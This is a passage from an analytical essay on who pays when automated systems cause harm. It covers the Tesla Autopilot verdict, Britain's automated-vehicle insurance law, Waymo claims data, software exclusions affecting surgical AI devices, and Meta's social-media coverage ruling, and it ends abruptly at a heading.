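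Her family and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that the car was defective because Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for, did not use a camera to check that the driver was watching, and did not brake for obstacles outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Tesla replied in its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) that McGee had overridden the car's cruise control by keeping his foot on the accelerator, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the plaintiffs, told a Bloomberg podcast that the car's cameras had detected the parked vehicle but the system neither alerted McGee nor braked.

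On 1 August 2025 the jury in Miami set compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the harm, at $129 million: $70 million for Angulo and $59 million for Benavides's parents. It held McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, so Tesla's share was $42.57 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

In Florida each wrongdoer generally owes only its own share of the compensatory damages, so the plaintiffs cannot collect McGee's $86.4 million from Tesla. McGee had already settled with them for an undisclosed sum, the Miami Herald reported. Florida did not require him to carry insurance for injuries to other people, and an ordinary driver's policy rarely pays more than a few hundred thousand dollars for one person's injuries. Even if McGee and his insurers had paid $5 million, more than $81 million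 of his share would remain unpaid.

The size of the harm is in dispute. The whole compensatory award was for pain, suffering and similar losses, which have no market price. Tesla argued that Angulo can walk and drive and that his damages should not exceed $15 million. The plaintiffs' lawyers had asked for $54 million for him, less than the jury awarded. Even Tesla's figure is 1,500 times the $10,000 of no-fault cover that a Florida driver had to buy.

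In its annual report for 2025, Tesla (2025) told investors that in most places it usually buys no outside cover for product liability claims over its vehicles, and that these claims will probably "have to be paid from company funds". So probably no product liability insurer will pay the verdict, and the plaintiffs depend on Tesla's solvency, which is not in doubt. Yet Tesla's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in the accounts, records only "an immaterial accrual" for the case, meaning the company has set aside very little to pay it.

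A company that insures itself also decides for itself whether to settle. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026), a news site on electric vehicles. Tesla had to weigh the whole risk, whereas an insurer with, say, a $60 million limit might have had its own reasons to accept or refuse the offer, since Tesla would have had to pay anything above the limit.

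### The appeal

In a decision published on 20 February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. She said the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Carrier Management. Tesla then appealed to the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's web page tracking the case, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

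Business groups, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association co-signed the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The association's members would not directly bear a self-insured carmaker's costs, but they insure many other manufacturers, and a broader definition of a defect would increase claims against them too. The brief argues that the plaintiffs faulted the Model S for lacking three features only because it already had some driver assistance, so Tesla could have reduced its exposure by offering none. That would be a perverse incentive if offering none were the only way to reduce exposure, but a maker could also restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and check that drivers are awake and looking ahead, as the plaintiffs said Tesla should have done.

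Florida limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. Judge Bloom applied the multiple to the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. The Chamber and Tesla would apply it only to Tesla's $42.57 million share, which would lower the limit to $127.71 million. They rely on a 2023 case in which the Florida Supreme Court compared a $16 million punitive award with a smoker's damages after they were halved from $300,000 to $150,000 for shared fault. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages in this case to the amount of compensatory damages.

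| Possible result | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| Florida's limit applies to Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Punitive damages no higher than Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| The same, with the lower compensatory damages Tesla asked for | $23m | $23m | $46m |
| No punitive damages | $42.57m | None | $42.57m |
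| Tesla wins on liability | None | None | Nothing |

Leaving aside legal costs and interest, Tesla saves money by refusing the $60 million offer only in the last three rows. Whether the plaintiffs receive the full $129 million at which the jury valued their losses depends on the punitive damages. Without punitive damages, they get Tesla's third of that sum and whatever McGee paid.

### Why insurers often cannot pay punitive damages

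Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. If an insurer paid them, its other policyholders would bear the cost through their premiums, so many American states refuse to enforce such cover. In 1983 Florida's Supreme Court held that a company cannot insure against punitive damages for its own misconduct, though it can insure against those it owes only because of an employee's actions. California and New York have similar rules, while Delaware allows the cover. Some large companies buy it from insurers in Bermuda under contracts that avoid the stricter states' law.

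If Tesla had bought $300 million of ordinary product liability cover and Florida law governed the policy, its insurer could have paid the $42.57 million but probably not the $200 million.

The rule can apply even when the insurer helped to cause the punitive award. A truck windscreen installed by a PPG Industries business came loose in a crash, leaving the driver badly hurt. PPG's insurer refused to settle within the policy's limit, and a jury later awarded $1 million in punitive damages. In 1999, California's Supreme Court held that the insurer did not owe PPG that money even if its refusal had been unreasonable.

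In Florida, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages needs clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), another Autopilot case, a Florida appeal court rejected a claim for punitive damages because the system was state of the art, complied with industry standards and came with warnings. Tesla says the facts of the Miami case were essentially the same. The plaintiffs in Miami had pointed to Elon Musk's public statements about Autopilot and to crash data that, according to Cummings, Tesla had deleted and a forensic expert recovered. Tesla denies a cover-up and says the judge found no bad faith in how it handled the data.

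Punitive damages give a rich company a reason to be careful that insurance cannot weaken, because the company pays them itself. They have little effect on a judgment-proof company. If a firm has a $1 million policy and no money in the bank, it loses nothing more when a jury adds $200 million in punitive damages, and its victims receive none of that $200 million.

### Britain's insurer-pays-first rule

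In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 addresses the split between driver and maker by making the motor insurer directly liable when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The victim has to prove only that the car caused the harm, wholly or in part, and not that anyone was careless or that the software had a defect. The insurer pays for death and injury without limit and for damage to other people's property up to the compulsory £1.2 million, but it does not have to pay under the Act for damage to the car itself.

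The person in the driving seat can also claim, because someone who has handed over control is as much a victim of the software as a pedestrian is. That person cannot claim if the accident was wholly their fault for letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate. An insurer may also refuse to pay an owner who altered the software without permission or failed to install an update that the owner should have known was critical to safety. In those cases the insurer must still pay an injured third party, but it can then recover the money from the policyholder.

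After paying, the insurer can recover from anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as the carmaker or a software supplier. The insurer must then prove the defect, but it has lawyers, engineers and perhaps many similar claims to compare. *Governing autonomous vehicles* (2018), a survey of national policies, says the proposal was meant to speed up compensation, and notes that no other government had by then amended its liability rules for such cars.

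The insurer's right to recover from the maker also affects prevention. If insurers can rarely prove a defect, car owners pay for faulty software through their premiums and the maker avoids most of the cost. Insurers can still charge more to cover models with bad records, which would make those cars harder to sell, but this puts slower and weaker pressure on the maker than having to pay damages.

British law would have changed who paid in both crashes. The driverless taxi's insurer would have paid the woman in San Francisco without an argument about whether the software's decision to pull over was negligent. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, a fund that motor insurers finance, would have covered the liability of the Nissan's untraced driver. McGee's crash would have fallen outside the 2018 Act because Autopilot requires constant supervision, so the person at the wheel is still legally the driver.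 But McGee's ordinary motor insurer would have owed the injury damages in full, and could then have sought a contribution from Tesla. British courts would have awarded far less than $129 million, and they rarely award punitive damages.

The Act's part on automated cars came into force on 21 April 2021, but it covers only vehicles on an official list of those that can safely drive themselves. The government had listed none when Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. The 2024 Act keeps the rule that the insurer pays first and replaces the list with an authorisation system, which the government planned to have fully running in the second half of 2027.

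### What the claims data allow insurers to price

If insurers must pay first, they need to know how often they will pay. The best evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and the reinsurer Swiss Re, which compared liability claims after crashes for Waymo's cars and for privately owned cars in the same postcodes. Waymo supplied its own claims and mileage. Swiss Re supplied the claims for private cars and estimated how far they had travelled. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out that this estimate may be inaccurate, which would distort the claim rate for human drivers.

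Their first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles. Waymo had no injury claims. Its property damage rate, based on only three claims, was 0.78 per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers.

Waymo and Swiss Re repeated the comparison at 25.3 million miles. Waymo had nine property damage claims, where human drivers would have had about 78, and two injury claims, both still open, where human drivers would have had about 26. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports reductions of 88 per cent for property damage and 92 per cent for injury. Compared with only the newest human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

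Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re both had an interest in the result, since Waymo benefits if regulators and passengers think its cars are safe, and Swiss Re hopes to do business in a growing market. Other evidence supports the result, though much of it also comes from Waymo's researchers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of driverless and human crashes, cites a 2025 study of crash reports over 56.7 million Waymo miles that found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Cummings calls comparisons with human drivers "apples to oranges" because robotaxi companies have remote staff to help the cars. That is a fair point about whether software drives better than people, but it matters less to an insurer, whose price covers the cars and the remote staff together.

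With so few claims, chance could have shifted the numbers considerably. Waymo had two injury claims, and a standard calculation for rare events gives a 95 per cent range of about 0.2 to 7.2. Even at the top of that range, its rate would be 72 per cent below the human rate. For property damage, the same method gives a range of 4 to 17 claims, and the reduction would be 78 per cent at the top of it. An insurer can be fairly sure that Waymo's cars produce far fewer claims than human drivers do in the cities and conditions of the study.

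The price of a policy also depends on how much each claim costs, which is much harder to estimate from the data. Suppose a property claim costs $6,000 on average and an injury claim $30,000. Waymo's eleven claims would then cost $114,000, or less than half a cent a mile. A $10 million crash like Cruise's would add 40 cents a mile if it happened once in 25 million miles, and 5 cents if it happened once in 200 million. Rare, severe crashes could therefore account for nearly the whole price.

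Going 25.3 million miles without such a crash would not prove that these crashes are rare enough to ignore. When an event has not happened in a given number of miles, statisticians divide three by those miles to get the highest plausible rate at 95 per cent confidence. Here that is one crash in about 8.4 million miles, or a cost of $1.19 a mile. Waymo had driven 200 million miles without anyone at the wheel by February 2026, about eight times as many as the claims study covered. Claims from all of those miles would narrow the range considerably, though serious injury claims can take years to settle.

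Actuaries have a formal way to combine a customer's own thin record with a larger benchmark, which they call credibility. The estimate is a weighted average:

estimated claim rate = *Z* × the customer's own rate + (1 − *Z*) × the benchmark rate

A common rule gives a record full weight, *Z* = 1, once it contains 1,082 claims, because the rate should then be within 5 per cent of the true rate nine times out of ten. Below that, *Z* is the square root of the number of claims divided by 1,082. For Waymo's nine property damage claims, *Z* is 0.09. Waymo's own rate was 0.36 claims per million miles and the human benchmark was 3.08, so giving Waymo's rate a weight of 0.09 and the benchmark the rest produces a rate of 2.83. An insurer that followed this rule mechanically would charge Waymo almost the same as human drivers, even though luck is very unlikely to explain nine claims when the human benchmark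 predicts 78. Other driverless fleets would be a better benchmark, but few have enough miles.

The weights would also have to change when the cars' operational design domain (the roads, speeds and weather the system can handle) expands to somewhere new. A record from dry streets in Phoenix is weaker evidence about snow in Denver, so an insurer would give it less weight until local claims accumulate. An insurer would also give the record less weight after a major software update, because the cars were running different code when the record was compiled. Waymo's record does not help to price insurance for Tesla's Autopilot, where a distracted driver may cause the crash.

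Losses can also accumulate because every car in a fleet runs the same program. An update that made it misjudge a certain kind of junction would put every car at risk on the same day. If such a failure has not happened before, past claim rates cannot show how likely it is. An insurer can cap its own loss with a yearly limit for the whole fleet, but the operator would have to pay any damages above that limit. If the operator could not pay, the people its cars had hit would bear the remaining loss.

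## Surgical software: between tech E&O and general liability

Unlike car owners, companies that make software to guide surgical instruments do not generally have to carry liability insurance under American law. These companies usually rely on their general liability and tech E&O policies, and each insurer may have written its policy assuming the other would pay for injuries.

### Where the two exclusions meet

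Buchalter considers the usual tech E&O exclusion for physical harm especially significant for companies that supply AI to healthcare, energy and manufacturing. The exclusion matters little while a supplier's CGL policy covers injuries, but the CGL insurer can add an endorsement that excludes injuries connected with software.

ISO publishes several of these endorsements, including CG 22 75, the professional liability exclusion for computer software. According to PropertyCasualty360's *CGL endorsements listing and brief description* (2016), it removes cover for injury or damage arising from the firm's software services or its failure to provide them, because such services are a professional risk "better covered by a professional liability policy". For a software firm, that policy is tech E&O, which has usually excluded injuries on the basis that the CGL covers them.

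CG 22 75 applies only to services connected with the firm's own software, so a contractor that maintains another company's program keeps its cover. Other forms may exclude the contractor's work. FC&S's *CG 22 77 09 97 Professional Liability Exclusion* (1997) describes that form as concerning electronic data processing, and CG 22 88, which PropertyCasualty360 lists among the 2013 forms, adds computer consulting and programming. A Canadian endorsement from Intact Insurance (2019) excludes bodily injury caused by errors in data processing "services" for others and also in "products or operations", so a firm could not keep its cover by arguing that it had sold a product.

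A hospital may ask its software supplier to promise to reimburse it for patients' claims. The standard CGL covers some promises of this kind, but CG 22 75 also removes that cover where the claim concerns the supplier's software services.

Professional exclusions made more sense in their original setting. A hospital's CGL insurer excludes medical treatment because the hospital also buys malpractice insurance, which covers injuries to patients. An article from IIABA, a trade association for insurance agents, describes this arrangement and reports that insurers later added professional exclusions to "all kinds of risks" for fear of E&O claims. A software firm that accepts such an exclusion often has no equivalent of malpractice insurance to cover injuries.

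If the warehouse software firm had CG 22 75 on its CGL policy and an ordinary tech E&O policy, neither insurer would pay the injured driver's $700,000, the neighbour's $1.8 million or the firm's legal fees.

### Rulings on each side of the gap

Courts have enforced these exclusions in cases of serious injury. *Computer Software Exclusion Barred Coverage for Wrongful Death Claim* (2012), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes a ruling against coverage for the software company Smartcop. A police officer's estate alleged that the officer died because Smartcop failed to update a GPS system it had supplied for a police vehicle. Smartcop's policy excluded injury arising from any service connected with "selling, licensing, franchising or furnishing" its software, wording that closely resembles PropertyCasualty360's description of CG 22 75.

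Smartcop argued that the exclusion did not apply to claims over a defective product and covered only services provided when the software was first sold. The federal court in southern Florida rejected both arguments. Whether the estate complained of a bad product or a bad service, the claim came from the company's duty to supply its software.

Litchfield Cavo's *Fort Lauderdale Attorney Prevails on Computer Software Exclusion in Coverage Dispute* describes a 2015 case in which the same court went further. Air pressure from a water valve severely injured someone trying to recalibrate flow meters. The software that monitored the valve had given inaccurate readings several times, and its programmer had recommended releasing the pressure. The judge ruled that the programmer's insurer did not even have to pay for a defence, because without the software nobody would have given that advice. Litchfield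 Cavo represented the insurer.

These are trial court decisions from one district, and Florida law gives "arising out of" a broad meaning even in an exclusion. A court that reads exclusions as narrowly as the New Jersey court did in the Merck case might hold that advice about a valve is too remote from supplying software for the exclusion to apply.

In one tech E&O case, a software and data-hosting company had moved a healthcare provider's medical records to a new system. A defendant in a later malpractice suit blamed the company's work and asked it to cover the cost. According to *Third-Party Complaint Seeking Indemnity from IT Company for Underlying Medical Malpractice Suit*, a federal court in Alabama ruled in 2018 that exclusions for medical services and bodily injury barred the company's claim against its insurer, Beazley. The claim against the company was for money, but the exclusions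 applied because it arose from a patient's injury.

### Buying the injury cover back

A software firm can ask its CGL insurer to remove the software exclusion (CG 22 75), or ask its tech E&O insurer for contingent bodily injury cover, such as the write-back in Embroker's form. That cover applies when the CGL insurer has correctly refused to pay because of the exclusion. The firm has to report the claim during the policy period, so it should notify both insurers without waiting for the CGL insurer's answer.

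The injury must also be the "direct result" of the firm's technology services. This test is narrower than "arising out of", so a CGL policy can exclude an injury that the tech E&O policy doesn't cover. Suppose the programmer in the water valve case had bought Embroker's cover. The CGL exclusion applied because the software was one link in the chain of events, but Embroker could still have argued that the injury resulted directly from the released pressure and only indirectly from the software. A surgeon who relies on a navigation screen similarly comes between the software and the patient.

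Not every buyer can get the write-back, which the insurance broker Burns & Wilcox offers only "in certain areas", according to its brochure. The broker also offers a combined E&O and general liability form. Buying both covers from one insurer avoids a dispute between two companies, although the combined form could still exclude the injury.

### The TruDi lawsuits

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon has chosen, according to the February 2026 Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*.

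Two patients of the surgeon Marc Dean sued in Texas after suffering strokes. Both had a sinuplasty, in which the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. Erin Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" Dean during her operation in June 2022 and that an injury to her carotid artery, which supplies the brain, caused a blood clot. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Donna Fernihough alleges that her carotid artery "blew" during an operation in May 2023.

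Fernihough also alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool, that Dean warned the company of unresolved problems, and that the company set a goal of only 80 per cent accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these allegations. Acclarent paid Dean more than $550,000 in consulting fees between 2014 and 2024, including at least $135,000 for work related to TruDi.

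Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, which were ongoing when Reuters reported on them. It says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" connecting TruDi or its AI to any alleged injury.

In roughly the three years before Acclarent added AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured. The increase cannot show that the AI was at fault, because reports may be incomplete or duplicated and the totals don't account for how many operations used the system.

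The best public evidence of a software fault is a recall. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records that one version of the software displayed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change" and warned of possible damage to the base of the skull. The two patients allege the same kind of error, but the recall notice does not mention AI, the fault involved a curette rather than a balloon, and Acclarent began the recall after both operations.

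### Which insurer would pay the patients

The companies, hospitals and surgeon have not published their policies, and no court has decided who is liable. The table is therefore an inference from standard forms. For each defendant, it assumes that the patient has proved liability.

| Defendant | Cover most likely to pay | What could prevent payment |
|---|---|---|
| An outside firm that wrote the software, if there was one | Contingent bodily injury cover, if it bought any | Software exclusion in the CGL; an injury that is not a "direct result" |
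| Device maker | Product liability cover | A low limit, or a large sum the maker must pay first |
| Distributor | Its own product liability cover, or the maker's | Relabelling the product; an injury that was entirely the distributor's fault |
| Hospital | Malpractice insurance | A claim that does not concern medical care |
| Surgeon | Malpractice insurance | A claim about consulting work instead of treatment |

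Acclarent's defence that it was only a distributor would matter to its insurers as well as the court. Texas law generally protects a seller that did not make the product, with some exceptions. A manufacturer can also add a distributor to its own CGL policy through the CG 20 15 endorsement, according to PropertyCasualty360. The endorsement does not cover a distributor that changes or relabels the product, or is solely to blame for the injury. The FDA's recall notice links TruDi to a clearance application from Biosense Webster, another Johnson & Johnson company, which is consistent with Acclarent's account. A group as large as Johnson & Johnson may also pay most product claims itself, as Tesla does.

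If Acclarent's cover was claims-made, the insurer at the time of the patient's claim would pay, and Integra may have bought Acclarent by then. The sale contract probably determines which company bears the cost.

The hospital and surgeon are the most likely to have insurance for a patient's injury, but Texas limits what they owe, capping damages for pain and suffering at $250,000 against a doctor. The cap does not apply to device makers, so a badly injured patient has a strong reason to sue the maker, even where the surgeon may have made a mistake.

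A patient could still go without full compensation if the software firm is uninsured. Suppose a Texas jury awards $10 million for medical care and lost earnings, and finds an outside software firm 40 per cent responsible, the device maker 35 per cent and the surgeon 25 per cent. Under Texas law, a defendant normally owes only its own share unless it is more than half responsible. If both of the software firm's insurers refuse to pay and the firm has no money, the patient cannot collect $4 million of the award. The patient's lawyers would try to avoid this by arguing that the device maker is responsible for the whole device, including its software.

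Insurers have little independent evidence on which to price cover for these devices. Most AI-enabled devices reach the American market without tests on patients, because their makers can cite earlier devices that had no AI. Reuters cites research that linked 60 authorised AI devices to 182 recalls, 43 per cent of which came within a year of authorisation. That is about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. An insurer therefore depends heavily on what the maker tells it about past injuries and claims, and a maker that leaves something out may lose its cover.

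### Intuitive Surgical and the undisclosed claims

Intuitive Surgical makes the da Vinci system, a robot whose arms a surgeon controls. The dispute over its insurance did not involve AI, and Intuitive had bought the right kind of policy. Illinois Union sold it $15 million of product liability cover for claims made in the year from 1 March 2013, with a limit of $5 million for each occurrence. Intuitive had to pay the first $5 million itself. Navigators sold it another $10 million of cover above Illinois Union's.

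According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Illinois Unions' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2016), Intuitive's lawyers began signing "tolling agreements" late in 2012, before the sale, with people who said the robot had injured them. Each agreement paused the legal deadline for suing, and in return the claimant delayed filing suit. The lawyers' list had 193 names at the end of December, 734 at the end of February and 2,248 by late June 2013.

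In January 2013 Intuitive filled in a renewal form for its existing insurer, Ironshore. One question was whether it knew of incidents "likely to result in a claim". Intuitive left that section blank, telling its broker that it thought Ironshore already had the information. The broker then sent the same form to Illinois Union, which had never insured the company's robots. Illinois Union asked for an update on open claims and received a list of 24, which included nobody with a tolling agreement.

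Intuitive's application did include a spreadsheet of more than 1,800 device reports to the FDA, including 26 of deaths and 168 of instrument fragments falling into a patient. The insurers therefore knew that the robot had been linked to serious injuries, but said they did not know how many people were preparing to file claims.

Illinois Union sued in October 2013 and Navigators in December. Both sought rescission, which cancels a policy from its start, so the insurer owes nothing under it. California allows rescission when a customer conceals an important fact, even unintentionally. But the customer doesn't have to disclose what the insurer already knows or ought to know, and an insurer can lose the right to rescind by failing to ask obvious questions.

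Intuitive countered in October 2015 with a suit for breach of contract. It wanted Illinois Union to cover 860 claims and Navigators to cover 111, according to Carrier Management. Illinois Union's full $15 million would have come to about $17,400 per claim, so Intuitive would probably have borne much of the cost even if it had won.

Judge Jon Tigar made two rulings in Intuitive's favour. In April 2016, in his *Order Regarding Intuitive Surgical's Right to a Jury Trial*, he decided that a jury should hear the contract claim before he considered rescission, because both depended on whether Intuitive had concealed the agreements. In May he refused to grant Illinois Union rescission without a trial. He held that the relevant date was 29 April 2013, when Illinois Union issued the final policy, not 27 February, when it issued a temporary one.

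That two-month difference mattered because three of Illinois Union's underwriters had testified that they learned of the agreements in March or April. They later changed the date to 23 May at the earliest. If a jury believed their first answers, the insurer had issued the policy knowing about the agreements and might have given up its right to cancel.

No court decided whether Intuitive had concealed anything. Navigators and Intuitive agreed to drop their claims against each other, and the district court dismissed Navigators' suit in September 2016. Mealey's (2017) reported that Illinois Union's suit ended in June 2017 after a settlement, with each side paying its own legal costs.

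The duty to disclose facts to an insurer could discourage AI firms from investigating their products carefully. In California, it covers facts "within [the customer's] knowledge". If the maker of an AI surgical device searched its logs for every time the software misplaced an instrument, it might have to declare each incident it found, and its premium could rise. A maker that never searched would have less to declare, and its insurer would find concealment harder to prove. Insurers can reduce this problem by asking for the logs before they set a price.

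Illinois Union's suit lasted three years and eight months, and Intuitive could afford to go without an insurer's money for that long. A small company facing hundreds of injury claims might have run out of money before the court reached a decision, even if its insurer was wrong.

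## Meta, chatbot deaths and the accident requirement

Meta's insurers argued that injuries from Facebook and Instagram were not accidents because Meta had designed both platforms on purpose, and a Delaware judge agreed in February 2026. Makers of AI chatbots face lawsuits over suicides and killings that contain some of the same allegations, so the judge's reasoning could affect whether insurers pay the families in those cases.

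### The suits and the policies

Judge Sheldon Rennie's ruling in the Delaware Superior Court case *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* (2026) arose from thousands of lawsuits, most of them grouped into two proceedings in California. The plaintiffs allege that Meta built its platforms to exploit children's psychological weaknesses and keep them online. *Insurance Coverage Fallout in the Wake of Social Media Addiction Ruling* (Salimbene and Fliegel, 2026) lists the disputed features as infinite scrolling, recommendation algorithms, frequent notifications and autoplaying videos.

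| Who is suing | Number | What they want Meta to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| People suing on behalf of children | About 3,400 complaints | Addiction, depression, self-harm and other injuries |
| School districts and local governments | About 1,700 complaints | The cost of responding to a youth mental health crisis |
| States | 43 | The same |

Meta's liability policies go back to its first year. A Hartford company insured "The Face Book, Inc." from 2004 to 2007, and a sister company insured Instagram in 2011 and 2012. Companies in the Chubb group sold Meta general liability cover from 2007 to 2016, with extra layers above it, and another umbrella layer from 2020 to 2023. At least seventeen other insurers were in the case. Old policies matter because the injuries may have built up over years. Jonathan Hardin, a lawyer for policyholders, said in *Meta Coverage Ruling Hinged On Intentional Conduct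 Claims* (Flesch, 2026) that several years' policies could apply to one claim.

The insurers refused most of the claims. They agreed to defend some of the individual suits under a "reservation of rights", meaning they pay the lawyers for now but may later refuse cover and ask for their money back. Hartford sued Meta in November 2024 in Delaware, where Meta is incorporated, and Chubb brought its own claims the next month. Both sides accepted that California law governed the policies.

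Meta wanted the coverage case to wait until the injury suits were over. California courts pause a coverage dispute if it depends on facts that will also be decided in the injury suits, so that a company does not have to fight its insurers and the plaintiffs over the same evidence at once. Judge Rennie refused because he could compare the complaints with the policies without deciding whether the allegations were true.

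### What counts as an accident in California

An insurer in California must defend a suit if the facts alleged, or other facts it knows, could bring the claim within the policy. To avoid this duty, it must prove that the policy cannot apply. Meta lost even though this rule strongly favors policyholders.

The policies covered bodily injury "caused by an Occurrence", which both sides agreed meant an accident. Judge Rennie asked whether the complaints alleged anything other than deliberate conduct and, if not, whether they alleged some "additional, unexpected, independent, and unforeseen happening" that produced the harm. Meta needed to succeed on one of these questions.

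On the first question, California courts look at what the policyholder did, not whether it meant to hurt anyone. In one of the cases Judge Rennie relied on, a woman hired contractors to cut down trees on land that she wrongly believed was hers. Their loss was not an accident because she wanted them cut down, whereas damage from a contractor dropping a chainsaw would have been.

Courts have applied the same rule to companies. They held that opioid makers and distributors acted deliberately when they promoted and shipped the drugs. In 2025 a federal court found that SureFire, which makes gun accessories, had no insurance coverage for negligence claims over a mass shooting, because the claims concerned how it chose to market its products and nobody alleged a mistake such as a misprint in an advertisement. SureFire's case was on appeal when Judge Rennie cited it.

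Meta accepted that the plaintiffs accuse it of designing the features to "maximize engagement". Judge Rennie found no mishap in the complaints comparable to a dropped chainsaw or a misprint, so he treated all the alleged conduct as deliberate. He acknowledged some tension in the case law, where courts treat a policyholder's intent as irrelevant but still consider its purpose. He interpreted purpose as the obvious, high-level motive, such as selling guns or cutting trees.

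The second question was whether something unforeseen had intervened. Judge Rennie used cases that set a low threshold for what a policyholder should foresee. A man who deliberately kicked someone in the groin had no cover for the injury, although he had not meant to cause it. A builder that laid carpet tiles over damp concrete had no cover for the moisture damage, because it knew of the risk but underestimated it. The judge concluded that addiction was likewise not a "mere fortuity" when a company had designed a platform to keep children on it for as long as possible.

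Meta also argued that other people had written the harmful posts. It relied on a 2018 California Supreme Court decision about a construction company accused of carelessly hiring a man who sexually abused a child. The abuse was deliberate, but from the employer's standpoint it was an accident. Judge Rennie thought Meta's position was closer to SureFire's, because Meta had engineered its algorithms to deliver other people's content and the creation of harmful content was a predictable result.

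### Why the negligence claims did not help

Every group of plaintiffs had accused Meta of some form of negligence, which most companies think their insurance covers. But California courts look at the facts alleged, and calling deliberate acts "negligent" does not make them accidents. The allegation that Meta "should have known" its features would hurt children did not make the harm accidental either, since it meant that the harm was foreseeable.

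The plaintiffs also accused Meta of negligently failing to warn users. Judge Rennie treated this as a claim that Meta had misled people about safety, and California courts do not count misrepresentation as an accident, even when it is careless. He wrote in a footnote that a failure to warn might provide a separate basis for cover, but that Meta had not argued it separately from its design choices. The next company to face such a case will presumably make that argument.

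The ruling covers only the duty to defend. The insurers conceded that the duty to pay damages might depend on evidence, so they did not ask the judge to decide it. Their position on damages is still strong, because California's Supreme Court has held that an insurer with no duty to defend a claim has no duty to pay damages for it, and section 533 of the state's Insurance Code separately bars cover for a policyholder's wilful acts.

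The schools and states would face further obstacles. Scott Seaman, who represents insurers, told Flesch that some of what governments want, such as civil penalties, may not count as "damages". According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026), Delaware's Supreme Court ruled for Chubb in 2022 because Ohio counties were suing the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for economic losses from the opioid epidemic.

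### Whether any designed product can cause an accident

Policyholders object that companies design every product on purpose. Meta warned in its brief that under the insurers' theory "any 'deliberate choice'" that led to an unforeseeable injury would void the cover. The warehouse software firm, for example, chose its controller's maximum charging rate for forklift batteries. If that choice is deliberate conduct and an overheated battery is a foreseeable result, the CGL insurer owes nothing for the fire.

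Malone and O'Neill, who represent policyholders, make the same complaint in *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend* (2026). They argue that a firm could build something carelessly, without meaning to hurt anyone, and lose its cover because designing is deliberate. They concede that other courts may limit the ruling to products that encourage people to spend time online.

Foreseeability causes policyholders the most trouble. A company is usually negligent only if it should have foreseen the harm, so a rule that foreseeable harm is no accident removes much of the cover for negligence. It leaves cover for slips, such as a typing error in the charging software, but little for bad judgement. Tom Baker, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out after the SureFire ruling that foreseeability is an easier test for insurers than the usual one of whether the policyholder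 expected or intended the injury (Bloomberg Law, *Insurer Wins in Opioid Cases Loom Over Gun, Climate Liability*, 2025).

Insurers reply that the rule has limits. Bryce Friedman of the law firm Simpson Thacher told Bloomberg Law that a company cannot call the harm accidental if it knew that the use it was promoting would injure people, though he called the matter a "line-drawing exercise". After the Meta ruling, Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Court Holds That Insurers Have No Duty To Defend* (2026) based the distinction on the company's overall purpose. On that reading, Meta has no cover because it was trying to get people to spend more time on the platform, and the injuries resulted from that extra time.

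Under the purpose test, the warehouse firm would keep its cover, since an overheated battery defeats the purpose of a charger. This is also the more sensible reading, because it gives the products part of a CGL policy some effect. But it does not fit all of the judge's precedents. The builder with the damp concrete wanted a sound floor and got a ruined one, yet the damage did not count as an accident. A software firm that shipped the controller after its tests had shown occasional overheating would have to explain why its case was different.

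The answer also depends on the state. Hawaii's Supreme Court held in 2024, in a dispute about climate change suits against a fuel company, that even reckless conduct can be an accident. Florida's Supreme Court held in 1998 that "accident" includes any injury the policyholder neither expected nor intended. The policyholder in that case was a builder who had put a house too close to the boundary because he thought he had permission, a mistake much like that of the woman with the trees. A federal court in New York went the other way in *Granite Ins. v. KM Tactical* (Carter, 2026). It relieved two insurers of defending a company that sells kits for untraceable guns because it found that none of the suits against the company alleged an accident.

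### The appeal

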